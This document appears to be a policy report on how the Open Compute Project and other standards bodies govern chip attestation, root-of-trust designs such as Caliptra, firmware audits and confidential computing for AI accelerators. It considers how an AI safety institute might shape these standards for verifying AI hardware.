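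Some of the work most relevant to AI security takes place in groups that the Open Compute Project lists in its directory as "semi-private workstreams". They include a group on reporting firmware integrity, another on GPUs for hyperscalers, and L.O.C.K. An outsider might first see a specification from one of these groups when its authors present it to a project, after they have settled the main choices.

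ANSI's balance rules apply to interest groups, but OCP limits leadership posts by company, so its policy does not cap the seats that chipmakers as a group may fill. In September 2025, every member of OCP's Steering Committee worked for a technology company.

The March 2024 policy also gives the losing side no right of appeal. Its glossary lists disputes among the matters the Steering Committee decides, so an objector might have to complain to the same people who held the vote. Only foundation staff can amend the policy, and the chief executive has final approval.

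These differences leave an OCP specification well short of a consensus standard, the kind that US agencies must generally prefer. Another body could supply the missing steps by adopting the text. Some members of OCP's committee could help. John Leung of Intel, who represents the hardware management project, also chairs working groups at DMTF. Dong Wei of Arm, who represents the firmware project, also sits on the board of PCI-SIG.

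### Could a safety institute win a vote?

If an AI safety institute could join OCP as an organization, it would need only the $5,000 Community tier to submit a specification. That tier would also let it vote for project leads and, after making a contribution that year, run for project lead itself. For $25,000, it could vote in Steering Committee elections and put forward a candidate. These sums are small for a government body, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

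The institute would first need the support of the project leads, who can reject an abstract, and then of the project's committee representative. It would then need eight votes on a committee of 14 people who work for companies that make or buy the hardware. The committee has approved security work before, and OCP runs a program of independent firmware audits called S.A.F.E. But a rule that opened a data center to outside inspection could impose costs on the members' employers.

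Under the 2023 rules, contributors also had to show that a product would be publicly available within 120 days, which an institute without a manufacturer could not promise. The 2024 policy does not repeat this condition, and a base specification can describe a feature before anyone has designed a product that uses it.

The institute's chances would be much better with industrial partners. All five contributions on the September 2025 agenda came from companies that make or buy hardware, although one meeting is a small sample. Two hyperscalers that buy drives and three companies that make them supported L.O.C.K. An attestation proposal with similar backing could plausibly pass, especially if operators could use it to check their own suppliers. The institute might then ask for a format that outside verifiers can also read, which would add little cost, and leave the question of who receives the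 data to a regulator or a contract.

A group could also avoid the committee vote by writing a requirements document, OCP's term for best practices and recommended guidelines. The project leads, their committee representative and the foundation must approve it, and the full committee gets two weeks to comment. The document would only be advice, but a hyperscaler could still copy its requirements into a purchase order.

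## Which security requirements has the Open Compute Project already adopted?

OCP's security project is the strongest precedent for putting AI security features into a voluntary standard. Since 2020, rival companies in the project have agreed on how a chip should identify itself, what it should report about its firmware, and how outside experts should review its code. Their aim was to protect data-center operators from attackers and from flaws in the hardware they buy, not to let outsiders check the operators themselves.

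### The first requirements and the badges

The Open Compute Project released its first root-of-trust requirements in late 2020. They called for every peripheral, such as a network card or drive, to have its own root of trust to check its firmware at startup. They also called for a main root of trust in the server, which would verify the server's firmware and then request signed measurements from each peripheral. The owner's policy would define which measurements were acceptable. One of the requirements documents listed the threats these features addressed and included a conformance checklist for vendors.

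OCP also planned three badges. Bronze required all the mandatory secure boot and attestation features, plus a conformance statement from the vendor. Silver added recovery from corrupted firmware and required the vendor to open part of its design to the community. Gold also required the optional features and fully open-source root-of-trust firmware. OCP expected to introduce the badges in 2021 and update them every year.

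The badges seem to have lapsed, since neither the audit program that OCP launched in 2023 nor its 2026 device requirements mention them. *Setting the Security Standard* (Lagar-Cavilla, 2022) describes a softer rule that was in place by 2022. Every OCP specification had to include a security section, but its writers could tailor the requirements to their product.

### What a device must measure

OCP's attestation specification dates from November 2020. Palmer (2023) edited the revised version, *Attestation of System Components v1.1*, with contributors from Google, Microsoft, Intel, Facebook and others. It requires measurements to cover everything that affects a device's security, including its executable code, security state and configuration. If someone turns on a debugging port that could compromise the device, the measurements must differ from those of a normal production device, or the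 verifier must be able to discover the change in another way.

At startup, each stage must measure the next before running it. When a device combines several measurements in one register, it should update the register like this:

new value = Hash(old value || new measurement)

The symbol || means that the device joins the two inputs before hashing them. Each value therefore depends on everything recorded before it, so malicious firmware that loads late can add to the record but cannot remove an earlier entry. A reset clears the register, but the device must then record the reset, and the server must repeat the whole attestation.

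The specification also requires measurements to exclude frequently updated information and settings that do not affect security, because they would make the results "brittle". A value that changed every hour, for example, would never match a verifier's list. This exclusion makes sense for firmware, but it probably rules out using the same measurements to record which jobs an accelerator has run.

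Palmer's text leaves several decisions to the operator, including whether to admit devices that cannot attest and who may request an attestation. The verifier can be a trusted service outside the server, so an inspector could technically fill that role. But an operator that refused to answer the inspector would still comply with the text.

### How Caliptra works

Caliptra is a small block of circuitry that gives a chip a root of trust. It has its own processor and firmware, and chip designers can build it into a CPU, GPU or drive controller. The circuit design and firmware are open source. CHIPS Alliance (2025), the open-source hardware group that hosts the project, intends companies to use them without modification, so that different chips behave consistently and outsiders can look for flaws.

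Caliptra derives its identity and signing keys at startup from a unique secret set in each chip during manufacturing. It measures its own firmware. Before the rest of the chip runs code or applies settings, it sends measurements of them to Caliptra, which stores them. When a verifier requests an attestation, Caliptra signs the stored measurements with a key that the verifier can trace back to the manufacturer through a chain of certificates. Caliptra takes up about a quarter of a square millimeter and creates its identity in less than 200 milliseconds, so chipmakers have little reason to object to its size or speed.

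Older designs often put the root of trust in a separate chip on the motherboard. According to CHIPS Alliance, an attacker with reasonable skill and physical access can defeat that chip's checks by attaching a device to the wiring. A root of trust inside the main chip is much harder to bypass. However, Caliptra's threat model excludes attackers who open the chip package, and it only recommends defenses against some less invasive physical attacks.

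### From version 0.5 to actual chips

AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced Caliptra 0.5 at OCP's summit in October 2022. Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft Azure, presented it as a common foundation for confidential computing. Version 1.0, released in early 2024, included identity, measurement and attestation.

The version 2.0 specification, published in July 2025, added post-quantum signatures, which should resist attacks by future quantum computers, and an optional subsystem for updating and recovering firmware. The circuit design for version 2.1 came out on October 15, 2025, according to CHIPS Alliance (2025). Microsoft says version 2.1 adds post-quantum key exchange, and the version also supports the L.O.C.K. specification for storage drives. CHIPS Alliance (2026) listed talks at OCP's October 2026 summit on version 2.2's new USB connection and the testing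 of its design.

It is harder to tell how many chips contain Caliptra. The 2.0 specification records commitments to use it in Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and in AMD's server products. It gives no model names or shipping dates, and the AMD commitment seems to refer mainly to CPUs. NVIDIA is a founder, but the specification lists no commitment from it. One named product is Axiado's TCU, a server security chip. Axiado says it demonstrated its Caliptra implementation with servers based on two generations of AMD's EPYC processors. None of this shows that Caliptra is in the accelerators that train large AI models.

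SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*, based on conversations with engineers at the 2022 summit, predicted that Microsoft and Google would require a Caliptra-based root of trust in every processor, network chip and storage controller supplied to their data centers. OCP's 2026 requirements call Caliptra only "preferable", but either company could still demand it in its own contracts.

### Who controls Caliptra

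Anyone can attend Caliptra's meetings, contribute code after signing an agreement, or build its hardware block into a chip. But the CHIPS Alliance presentation *Caliptra* says that a technical committee of the four founding companies decides major technical issues by a three-quarters vote. The committee also controls the project's governance and trademark licensing.

If each of Caliptra's four founders has one vote, a change needs three votes and any two founders can block it. AMD and NVIDIA, which sell accelerators, could block a feature that both cloud companies wanted, and vice versa. A safety institute could write a feature that recorded chip usage but could not vote for it. The open-source licence would let the institute publish a modified version of Caliptra, but a chipmaker that adopted it might lose the right to call its product Caliptra. Companies that want to use the trademark need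 an audit, which Tetrel, a security firm, lists among its services in *Open Compute Project*.

### The 2023 audit

Caliptra's openness made an independent audit easier to arrange and publish. In August and September 2023, Microsoft hired the security firm NCC Group to examine version 0.9. Two consultants spent 30 person-days on the firmware, including the permanent code that runs first.

NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023) says the Caliptra audit found 26 vulnerabilities. The full report, *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023), gives a less alarming breakdown of two high-risk findings, five medium, six low and 13 "informational". The informational findings covered matters such as confusing interfaces, not current vulnerabilities.

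One high-risk flaw undermined Caliptra's main purpose. Caliptra shared a hashing circuit with the rest of the chip, and a malicious component that interfered with the circuit at the right moment could make Caliptra verify a clean copy of the firmware but run a malicious one. The other high-risk flaw let changes made for one user of Caliptra's identity service affect the measurements reported for another.

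By October 13, the Caliptra team had fixed all the findings except an informational one, whose risk it accepted. The team could fix them this quickly partly because the audit came before version 1.0. The first code Caliptra runs can't be changed once the chip is made, so the same flaws would have been much harder to fix in finished products.

Kisliakov and colleagues also pointed out a weakness in the design. At the time, another part of the chip had to load Caliptra's firmware, and Caliptra could not verifiably measure the code that did the loading, so the chain of trust began with that other component rather than Caliptra. The version 2.0 subsystem partly addresses this, because Caliptra loads the firmware of the controller that works alongside it.

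The auditors were less confident about fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs a chip's voltage or timing to make it skip an instruction. Caliptra's software defenses protected only some functions, and the auditors compared adding more to "whack-a-mole". They recommended hardware sensors.

### The S.A.F.E. audit program

NCC Group did the Caliptra audit under an OCP program called the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.). Microsoft and Google launched the program with OCP in October 2023, according to *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework* (Bryankel, 2023), a post on Microsoft's Azure blog. Cloud companies had been commissioning separate audits of the same devices and keeping the results to themselves. Under S.A.F.E., a vendor can show its source code to one reviewer and share the results with all its customers.

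Under the Open Compute Project's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2024), a technical committee approves the security reviewers, giving most weight to their sample reports. New reviewers spend a year on probation, after which each renewal lasts one to three years. The committee can remove a reviewer for poor work. Reviewers may not belong to a company they audit or be affiliated with a firm that sells vulnerabilities. However, the vendor chooses its own reviewer from the approved list, so a reviewer with a reputation for leniency might attract business.

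The vendor and reviewer agree on one of three scopes for the review. Scope 1 covers the source code and architecture, including secure boot and attestation code. Scope 2 adds the boundaries between a device's components, such as those around a trusted execution environment. Scope 3 adds resistance to physical attacks. Different parts of a chip can have different scopes, such as scope 3 for its root of trust and scope 2 for its main processor cores.

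After the vendor has had a chance to fix any problems, the reviewer checks the changes and prepares a detailed report, which usually stays private, and a signed short report. The short report identifies the firmware version by its hash and lists the vulnerabilities with severity scores. Every production version of the firmware needs a review, but IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Assessments* estimates that reviewing a later version takes 75–90% less effort than reviewing the first.

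These short reports could help a verifier decide which firmware to approve. It could accept a device only if a published report covered the measured firmware. Intel planned to demonstrate such a check at OCP's 2023 summit. Keysight's *OCP SAFE Security Evaluation* says the program is moving from hashes of firmware files to the measurements devices produce while running, which should make matching more reliable.

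An OCP S.A.F.E. review has no pass mark. *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) explains that a review shows only that an approved reviewer followed a common process. Customers must decide for themselves whether the remaining flaws are acceptable. The vendor decides whether to publish the short report, but must publish it to claim OCP's endorsement.

AMD's MI300X accelerator, an SK hynix drive and Caliptra were among the first products to go through the process. OCP's framework does not include a total number of products reviewed. The number of published reports is only a minimum, because vendors may withhold them, and the devices with the worst results are probably the least likely to appear.

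Microsoft signs other companies' startup software, including code on add-in cards, so that computers with secure boot will run it. Since October 20, 2025, it has required most companies seeking this signature to get at least a scope 1 S.A.F.E. review every 12 months, according to IOActive. Microsoft could impose this rule because vendors needed its signature.

### What S.O.L.I.D. requires of accelerators

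S.A.F.E. gave reviewers a process but did not specify which protections vendors should build. OCP did so on January 27, 2026, with version 1.0 of Securing Of Latest Infrastructure Devices (S.O.L.I.D.). Tetrel describes S.O.L.I.D. as the minimum that cloud providers expect from devices. *Requirements* (Hummel, 2026) uses "must" for most provisions and "preferable" for a few.

A companion page by Hummel (2026) lists which requirements apply to each kind of product. An accelerator must meet the general requirements for all devices, as well as those for system memory and roots of trust. The main provisions for accelerators are:

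| Subject | Must | Preferable |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware signatures | The vendor signs production firmware with a post-quantum algorithm, and the device checks the signature before installing or running it | The customer signs too, and the vendor keeps a transparency log of its signatures |
| Rollback protection | The device refuses to replace newer firmware with an older version and run it | |
| Measurement | A root of trust measures firmware and security settings, and the device reports them on request through SPDM 1.5 or later | |
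| Memory | The device encrypts system memory | |
| PCIe connections | The device encrypts and protects data in third-party data centers or where the platform supports confidential computing | |
| Root of trust | The root of trust resists fault injection and side-channel attacks | |
| Outside review | An approved reviewer examines the design and source code under S.A.F.E., and someone publishes the short report | |

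SPDM is DMTF's protocol for requesting measurements from a device. OCP's 2023 attestation specification accepted version 1.2, but S.O.L.I.D. requires version 1.5 because that version supports post-quantum algorithms. Version 1.5 may not have been finished when S.O.L.I.D. came out. In August 2026, CHIPS Alliance still described a feature that OCP hoped to see added to version 1.5.

Rollback protection stops an attacker from reinstalling old firmware that has a known flaw. Signature checks alone would not prevent this, because the old version's signature is still valid. A reviewer can easily test the requirement by trying to install an old version and seeing whether the device runs it.

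It is less clear whether the memory rule covers high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to a GPU's processor and usually holds model weights during computation. The rule applies to accelerators, but the text does not mention this type of memory. Hummel describes system memory as "like DDR", the ordinary memory attached to a CPU, and gives only Intel and AMD CPU features as examples of encryption. A vendor could plausibly argue that the rule does not cover high-bandwidth memory.

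Some protections do not apply to every accelerator. A hyperscaler that runs accelerators in its own building without confidential computing does not need encrypted PCIe connections. S.O.L.I.D. requires a dedicated root of trust, preferably Caliptra, in servers and in accelerators outside a server enclosure. A GPU card inside a server also needs a root of trust to measure its firmware, but S.O.L.I.D. states no preference for Caliptra in that case.

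The transparency log might be more useful to an outsider than many of the mandatory features. A valid signature shows that the vendor approved the firmware, but the vendor could secretly sign a special version for one customer. A complete public log would expose the extra version. S.O.L.I.D. makes the log optional, perhaps because a cloud company that trusts its supplier needs it less.

Even "must" requirements allow some flexibility. Hummel says the requirements are not meant as definite specifications and asks vendors to do their best to comply with their "spirit". Vendors declare their own compliance, and S.A.F.E. reviewers check the declarations, according to Tetrel. When a device misses a requirement, the reviewer documents whether it is still secure, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*. A buyer can then accept or refuse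 the device.

According to IOActive's newer description of S.A.F.E., reviewers now check devices against "OCP S.A.F.E. Product Requirements", which also vary by product type. These may be S.O.L.I.D. under a new name. IOActive also says that AI-assisted review will become mandatory on January 1, 2027.

### Weights, workloads and regulators

S.O.L.I.D. does not mention model weights. It protects them only as it does any other customer data, by requiring devices to isolate customers from each other and to offer a way to erase customer data between uses. These rules would stop one cloud customer from finding another's model on a shared accelerator, but would not stop an employee with legitimate access from copying the weights. They also do not make access to the weights depend on a successful attestation.

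OCP's requirements also don't include any record of workloads. Two accelerators with identical firmware produce matching measurements even if one is training a model and the other is answering users' questions. The erasure rule could interfere with usage verification, since a record covering months of activity would have to survive when the device deletes customer data. A future specification would need to treat the record separately from customer data and keep confidential details out of it.

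The security information is meant mostly for customers. S.O.L.I.D. requires vendors to tell customers about vulnerabilities and incidents on an agreed timeline, but it does not require them to inform a regulator. Anyone, including a regulator, can read a published S.A.F.E. report, but it describes a device's firmware, not how a particular data center uses the device.

More recent work at OCP could give parties other than the manufacturer a larger role in attestation. Engineers from Google and AMD have developed a way for data-center operators and their tenants to install their own identity certificates on a device after checking its existing identity and measured state. An inspector might also use this mechanism, but only if the operator agreed or a law required it. The October 2026 summit program also included a panel on using Caliptra and TEEs for "end-to-end attestation of AI workloads",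 focused on running AI across sites with different owners.

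## Who writes the attestation and trusted execution specifications, and how do they fit together?

OCP's rules for accelerators rely on protocols that other groups control. For example, S.O.L.I.D. requires each device to report its measurements through SPDM, which DMTF wrote and can revise. Several organizations specify parts of the path from a chip's firmware to a decision to trust the server, and chipmakers fill the remaining parts with their own designs.

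### Five organizations and their layers

The Trusted Computing Group (TCG) specifies how a device identifies and measures itself. Its Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip, or an equivalent function inside a larger chip, that generates keys and holds measurements of a server's startup. Its Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) gives a device a cryptographic identity with very little extra hardware. TCG also defines reference integrity manifests, signed lists of the measurements a healthy device should report.

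DMTF, which writes standards for managing computers, specifies the security messages that components exchange. Its Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) lets one component check another's identity and firmware and open an encrypted session with it. DMTF's *SPDM 1.4 Features* (2025) lists secure communication "over any transport" among the protocol's goals, so the same messages can travel over different kinds of wiring.

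PCI-SIG owns PCI Express (PCIe), the usual connection between a CPU and its GPUs, drives and network cards. Its president told StorageNewsletter that PCIe's security features incorporate SPDM. PCI-SIG's Component Measurement and Authentication (CMA) applies SPDM to PCIe devices, and its Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protects the traffic on the link. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) governs how a device joins a virtual machine's trusted environment.

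The IETF works at the network level. It published the attestation architecture by Birkholz and colleagues, known as RATS, which defines the roles of verifier and relying party. It also published the Entity Attestation Token (EAT), a common format for signed claims about a device, such as its model, its measurements and whether debugging is on.

GlobalPlatform writes specifications for TEEs and for secure elements, the tamper-resistant chips in phones and payment cards. Its TEE documents mostly define the functions an application can call from inside the protected environment. Many phones use this kind of TEE, but AI servers mostly use designs from CPU and GPU makers.

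Because each organization covers one layer, someone also has to specify how the layers connect. The Trusted Computing Group (TCG) has written several of these specifications, called "bindings". One describes how to carry DICE evidence in SPDM messages, and another expresses TCG's reference manifests in an IETF format. TCG is taking comments until December 20, 2026 on a draft for communicating with a TPM over an encrypted SPDM session. Other groups can then combine the specifications. For example, a server specification from RISC-V, the organization behind an open processor design, cites the TPM, DICE, SPDM and Caliptra together.

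### The chipmakers' own designs

Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), AMD's SEV-SNP and Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) each isolate a whole virtual machine from the host computer's software. The companies publish the specifications, but no committee votes on them, and the three designs are incompatible.

NVIDIA's confidential computing extends the protection to GPUs. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, it works on Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin GPUs and encrypts model weights, training data and users' prompts while they are in use. It covers computers on customers' own premises and in the cloud.

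The Confidential Computing Consortium, a Linux Foundation project, promotes confidential computing, works on shared definitions and hosts open-source software. It is easy to confuse with the standards bodies because many of the same companies are members. DMTF and PCI-SIG write the protocols between CPUs and GPUs, and the chipmakers develop the TEEs, so a campaign to change either would have to approach them rather than the consortium.

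### Who may join, who votes and who sees the drafts

The Trusted Computing Group (TCG) admits companies, governments, universities and non-profits. It charges $15,000 a year for a vote in every work group, or $10,000 for a vote only in what it calls Solution work groups. Cheaper memberships, which start at $2,500, carry no vote. Government agencies, academic institutions and special interest groups can join free as liaisons, who take part in work groups but cannot vote. An AI safety institute could therefore follow the work on DICE at no cost.

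TCG also publishes its drafts for comment, usually for about 60 days, before it finalizes them. Anyone can download a draft and send comments, but TCG does not promise in its instructions to answer them in writing, whereas ASHRAE must. Members license their patents to each other on "reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms, which allow a fee, unlike the free licences that OCP requires.

Companies can join DMTF at several membership levels, and members vote on specifications through its working groups. Outsiders can comment on drafts. DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2024), a draft of version 1.4, invited public review in a cover note and warned that the text might change "profoundly and without notice".

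PCI-SIG has one membership tier, which includes voting rights. It had reached 1,000 member companies by December 2024, and any member may run for its board, according to insideHPC's *PCI-SIG Reaches 1000 Member Companies Worldwide* (2024). PCI-SIG's *Membership* describes membership as open to "any company" in one place and to "everyone" in another, so it is unclear whether a government institute would qualify. Members can submit change requests, which technical work groups consider.

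PCI-SIG is also the most closed of these bodies to non-members. It released the first review draft of PCIe 8.0 only to members, according to Signal Integrity Journal's *The PCIe 8.0 Specification, Version 0.3 is Now Available to Members*. In their joint work, PCI-SIG and DMTF share information only among companies that belong to both, according to an agreement published by DMTF. An outsider would therefore have the least access to the committees that decide how a GPU joins a trusted environment.

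The IETF has no formal membership, so anyone can join a working group's mailing list and take part as an individual. Drafts are public from the start. The group's chairs judge, without a formal vote, whether it has reached "rough consensus", which means the group has considered the objections even if some people still disagree. This makes the IETF the easiest venue for a safety institute to enter, but IETF documents mostly govern evidence after a chip has produced it.

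GlobalPlatform gives more influence to members who pay more. Full members pay $37,000 a year and have "heavily weighted" votes in committees and at board level, according to GlobalPlatform's *Membership Levels* (2025).

ISO and IEC, the two main global standards bodies, have adopted some of these specifications as international standards, including TCG's TPM 2.0. They published SPDM in February 2026 as *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026). This should make SPDM easier to cite in a US government contract, since agencies must generally prefer consensus standards. But the international edition can fall behind DMTF's own. It came out months before DMTF is known to have finished version 1.5, which S.O.L.I.D. requires.

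### From power-on to the key for the weights

Suppose an AI company rents a server with eight GPUs and wants to load encrypted model weights without letting the data center's operator read them. The company's key server will release the decryption key only if the machine passes attestation. The process combines shared specifications with the chipmakers' own technology:

| Step | Shared specification | Vendor or operator's part |
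|---|---|---|
| Each component measures its firmware | TPM and DICE (TCG) | The choice of what to measure |
| The CPU starts a confidential virtual machine | None | TDX, SEV-SNP or CCA |
| Each GPU proves its identity | SPDM (DMTF) and CMA (PCI-SIG) | The CPU's security manager and the GPU maker's certificates |
| An encrypted link opens to each GPU | IDE (PCI-SIG) | The CPU's security manager |
| The virtual machine admits each GPU | TDISP (PCI-SIG) | TDX Connect or SEV-TIO, and isolation inside the GPU |
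| The GPUs exchange data | None | NVLink |
| A verifier checks the evidence | RATS and EAT (IETF), reference manifests (TCG) | Report formats, root certificates and reference values |
| The key server releases the key | None that requires attestation | The AI company's policy |

**Measurement.** When the server powers on, its startup code stores its chain of measurements in the TPM. A GPU that uses DICE begins with a secret that its manufacturer set in the chip, then derives a new secret for each stage of firmware:

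next secret = F(current secret, Hash(next stage's code))

F is a one-way function, so later firmware cannot calculate an earlier secret from its own. Each stage also creates a signing key for the next stage and issues a certificate for that key, which includes a measurement of the next stage's code. Altered firmware gets a different key and a certificate that shows the change. Caliptra uses this method, but a chipmaker can use another root of trust and decides which settings count as part of the code.

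**The virtual machine.** The CPU then creates a virtual machine whose memory the host's operating system cannot read. It measures the machine's initial contents and can sign a report about them. From this point, the process depends on which company made the CPU. Ruiloba Portilla explains that AMD's report relies on a key fused into the processor during manufacturing. AMD's SEV-SNP can produce a report at any time, while earlier versions could do so only when the virtual machine started. But a later report still contains the measurement from launch, so it would not reveal that an attacker had since taken over a program inside the virtual machine.

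**Authentication.** At this stage the GPUs are still outside the protected environment. The CPU platform asks each GPU for its certificates and sends it a random number. The GPU signs a reply that includes the number, which shows that the reply is fresh and that the GPU holds the private key matching its certificate. It also returns its signed measurements. SPDM defines these messages, and the CPU platform and GPU then use SPDM to agree on the keys for an encrypted session.

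A component called the TEE security manager runs this exchange, so that the virtual machine can later rely on the manager to verify the GPU. The host's operating system could run the exchange too, but the virtual machine has no reason to trust the host. On AMD's chips, the manager is firmware on a separate processor. Intel and Arm use protected software on the main CPU, according to *PCIe Link Encryption and Device Authentication*, a request to add these features to Linux.

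The security manager uses the SPDM session to send encryption keys for the PCIe link. Hardware at each end installs the keys and encrypts all later traffic, as the tutorial *PCIe Security* describes. Someone who taps the link would see only encrypted data, and the hardware would detect any attempt to change it.

Even with an encrypted link, the host still configures the GPU and could redirect its access to memory. Under TDISP, the host assigns the GPU to the virtual machine, and the GPU locks its configuration. The virtual machine then requests a report on the GPU's settings and decides whether to accept the GPU. Only an accepted device moves from the "locked" state to the "run" state, according to a Linux patch titled *PCI/TSM*. The GPU can then read and write the virtual machine's private memory directly. A change to the locked settings puts the GPU into an error state, which ends that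 access.

The CPU makers implement their side of TDISP differently. Intel's version is called TDX Connect, and AMD's is called SEV Trusted I/O (SEV-TIO). The GPU's side varies too. Williams (2025), in *PCI/TSM*, a set of Linux patches, wrote that each device's security manager has "its own idiosyncratic behaviors" when it moves between TDISP states, but still found enough in common to write one shared library for all the vendors.

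Intel can limit these differences by requiring devices to follow SPDM, IDE and TDISP to work with its security manager. The *TEE-IO Device Validation Utility* tests whether they do. TDISP is optional under the PCIe standard, so Intel's requirement may affect GPU makers more than the standard does.

Many systems use an older method that doesn't need TDISP. The virtual machine encrypts data and copies it to a "bounce buffer", an area of ordinary memory that the GPU can reach. The GPU then fetches and decrypts the data. The host can access the buffer but can't decrypt its contents. An NVIDIA white paper on Hopper and Blackwell describes both methods, and NVIDIA release notes describe a bounce buffer for the mode that assigns a single GPU to a virtual machine. The extra copying and encryption slow down transfers, which is one reason AMD and others developed TDISP.

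A large model's weights don't fit on one GPU, so a server's eight GPUs must exchange data over NVLink, and NVIDIA alone controls how NVLink protects that data. On Hopper servers, NVIDIA offers a mode that places eight GPUs and four NVLink switches inside one confidential virtual machine. The verifier checks both the GPUs and the switches, but data travels between them unencrypted, which improves performance. Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic in hardware. NVIDIA says this works across up to eight GPUs and that inference with confidential computing can reach 98% of normal speed.

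In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user found that NVLink did not appear in a confidential virtual machine with eight GPUs. Someone replied that a later release would add support, and a user eventually confirmed that it worked with a newer driver.

The virtual machine now collects its own report from the CPU and one from each of the eight GPUs, and sends all nine to a verifier. On a Hopper server, the four switches would bring the total to 13. The verifier checks that each signature leads back to a certificate it trusts, that the reports are fresh, and that the measurements match its reference values. It also needs evidence that all nine reports describe the same machine. Otherwise, a dishonest operator could pair a genuine virtual machine with reports from GPUs elsewhere.

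The IETF's architecture describes two ways to deliver the result. The machine can obtain a signed result from the verifier and present it to the key server, or the key server can receive the raw evidence and forward it to the verifier for checking. EAT provides a common format for the evidence and the result. Arm based its CCA reports on EAT, but Intel and AMD use their own formats, so a verifier needs separate software for each format.

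**Key release.** The virtual machine creates a key pair and includes a hash of the public key in its signed report. After the report passes verification, the key server encrypts the weights' decryption key with that public key. The operator can copy the encrypted message but cannot read it, because the private key never leaves the virtual machine. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its protected memory and sends them to the GPUs.

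No specification in this chain requires the key server to refuse a machine that fails attestation. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) warns that attestation has no effect on security if the verifier only logs results that nobody reads. The AI company must write the refusal into its own policy, or a customer or regulator must require it.

### How ready the software is

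Server operators also need an operating system that supports these protocols. In October 2025, Williams described a plan to add them to Linux in stages. Link encryption would come first, then the steps that let a virtual machine lock and accept a device, then direct access to private memory, and then device attestation.

Linux 6.19, released in February 2026, included PCIe link encryption and device authentication, according to Kernel Newbies' *Linux 6.19* (2026). AMD's changes for the virtual machine's side of TDISP, which Kardashevskiy posted as *PCI/TSM*, were still under review that month. Chipmakers can support customers sooner with their own modified versions of Linux. NVIDIA's release notes for Blackwell list one such version for the host computer when it uses Intel TDX, while the virtual machine runs Ubuntu 24.04. An outside verifier has to trust the operating system inside the virtual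 machine, but not the host's.

### The survey of 84 standards

In late 2025, Ruiloba Portilla, with Aarne as mentor, surveyed standards relevant to verifying AI hardware. The survey lists 84 standards and specifications from 19 organizations, and Ruiloba Portilla rated 46 of them as highly relevant. GlobalPlatform accounts for 17 of the 84, the IETF for 16, ISO/IEC for 11 and TCG for eight.

Attestation protocols are among the strongest functional groups, with 17 entries, nearly all rated highly relevant. Only one entry covers runtime protection, which defends software against attack while it runs. This gap matters for AI training because a run can last for months after the startup measurements. The survey also found no universal attestation protocol across TEEs, so a verifier that checks several brands of chip needs a separate method for each.

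Ruiloba Portilla's survey classifies only 12 of the standards, or 14%, as "GPU-applicable" and another 47 as "accelerator-agnostic". The second category includes SPDM, the protocol that the GPUs in the example use to identify themselves, and the two categories together make up 70% of the list. The survey treats the 14% figure as evidence that security standards have neglected the chips that do most AI computation. The figure shows that few standards deal specifically with GPUs or their connections, but it is a poor measure of how many a GPU could use.

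The counts are also rough because AI tools did much of the work. Ruiloba Portilla asked Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT to find relevant standards, then used AI tools to sort and describe them and rate their relevance. A person double-checked the output. AI tools also helped judge whether the standards met the verification requirements.

In the full list, the relevance notes appear to be misaligned with their rows. For example, the note beside SPDM is about isolating virtual machines. The only runtime-protection standard is rated low relevance in the text but medium in the list. The TPM specification appears twice, once under TCG and once as an ISO/IEC standard.

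An organization can also rank highly just because it divides its work into many documents. Two of GlobalPlatform's 17 entries are lists of corrections, and the survey rates only four of the 17 as highly relevant. The eight-GPU example uses none of GlobalPlatform's specifications, while PCI-SIG, with four entries, controls several of the steps. Twelve of the IETF's 16 entries were unfinished drafts. The survey is useful as a catalogue and as a guide to possible gaps, but each gap needs checking against the specifications.

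TDISP and IDE were available to secure the channel between a CPU's TEE and GPU memory when Ruiloba Portilla's survey appeared. The survey is therefore wrong to include this channel among the gaps it reports, with the claim that "no standard specifically governs the secure channel." Solomon (2023), in *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL*, reported that PCI-SIG had recently added TDISP to PCIe after almost two years of work. Ruiloba Portilla also lists TDISP, IDE and CMA in the survey and rates all three as highly relevant.

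TDISP requires a device to isolate a virtual machine's data from the host, but the GPU's designer decides how to protect that data once it reaches the GPU's own memory. TDISP also applies only to PCIe and the related CXL connection, not to NVLink. NVIDIA uses a version of NVLink even between CPU and GPU in combined modules such as those in the Vera Rubin rack, so a standard that required TDISP for every accelerator would not cover the main connection in some of the newest AI systems.

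### Who holds the root keys and reference values

A verifier can check a GPU's signature only by following a chain of certificates to a root key it already trusts. The GPU's manufacturer normally holds that root key. The manufacturer certifies each chip before shipping it and publishes the reference measurements for its firmware. The technical notes *What is PCIe?* describe this arrangement for PCIe devices, where the manufacturer supplies both the root certificate and the expected measurements, and the virtual machine compares those measurements with the ones the device reports.

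In the eight-GPU example, an outsider would have to trust at least two companies, one for the CPU and one for the GPUs. If either company's root key leaked, an attacker could create certificates for devices that do not exist. The company could also do this itself. No measurement would expose a fake device, because whoever made it could program it to report the values the verifier expected.

Running an independent verifier reduces this dependence but doesn't remove it. Intel's older attestation system routed checks through a service that Intel ran. Its newer system lets other organizations run their own attestation infrastructure, as Ruiloba Portilla notes. They can set their own policies and avoid telling Intel which machines they are checking, but they still have to accept Intel's certificates as proof that a chip is genuine.

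A customer is better protected when different companies make the chips and run the data center because, as TCG's article points out, a fake would then require the two companies to collude. But cloud companies increasingly design their own accelerators. If an inspector wanted to check Google's use of its TPU chips, for example, Google would be vouching for its own hardware.

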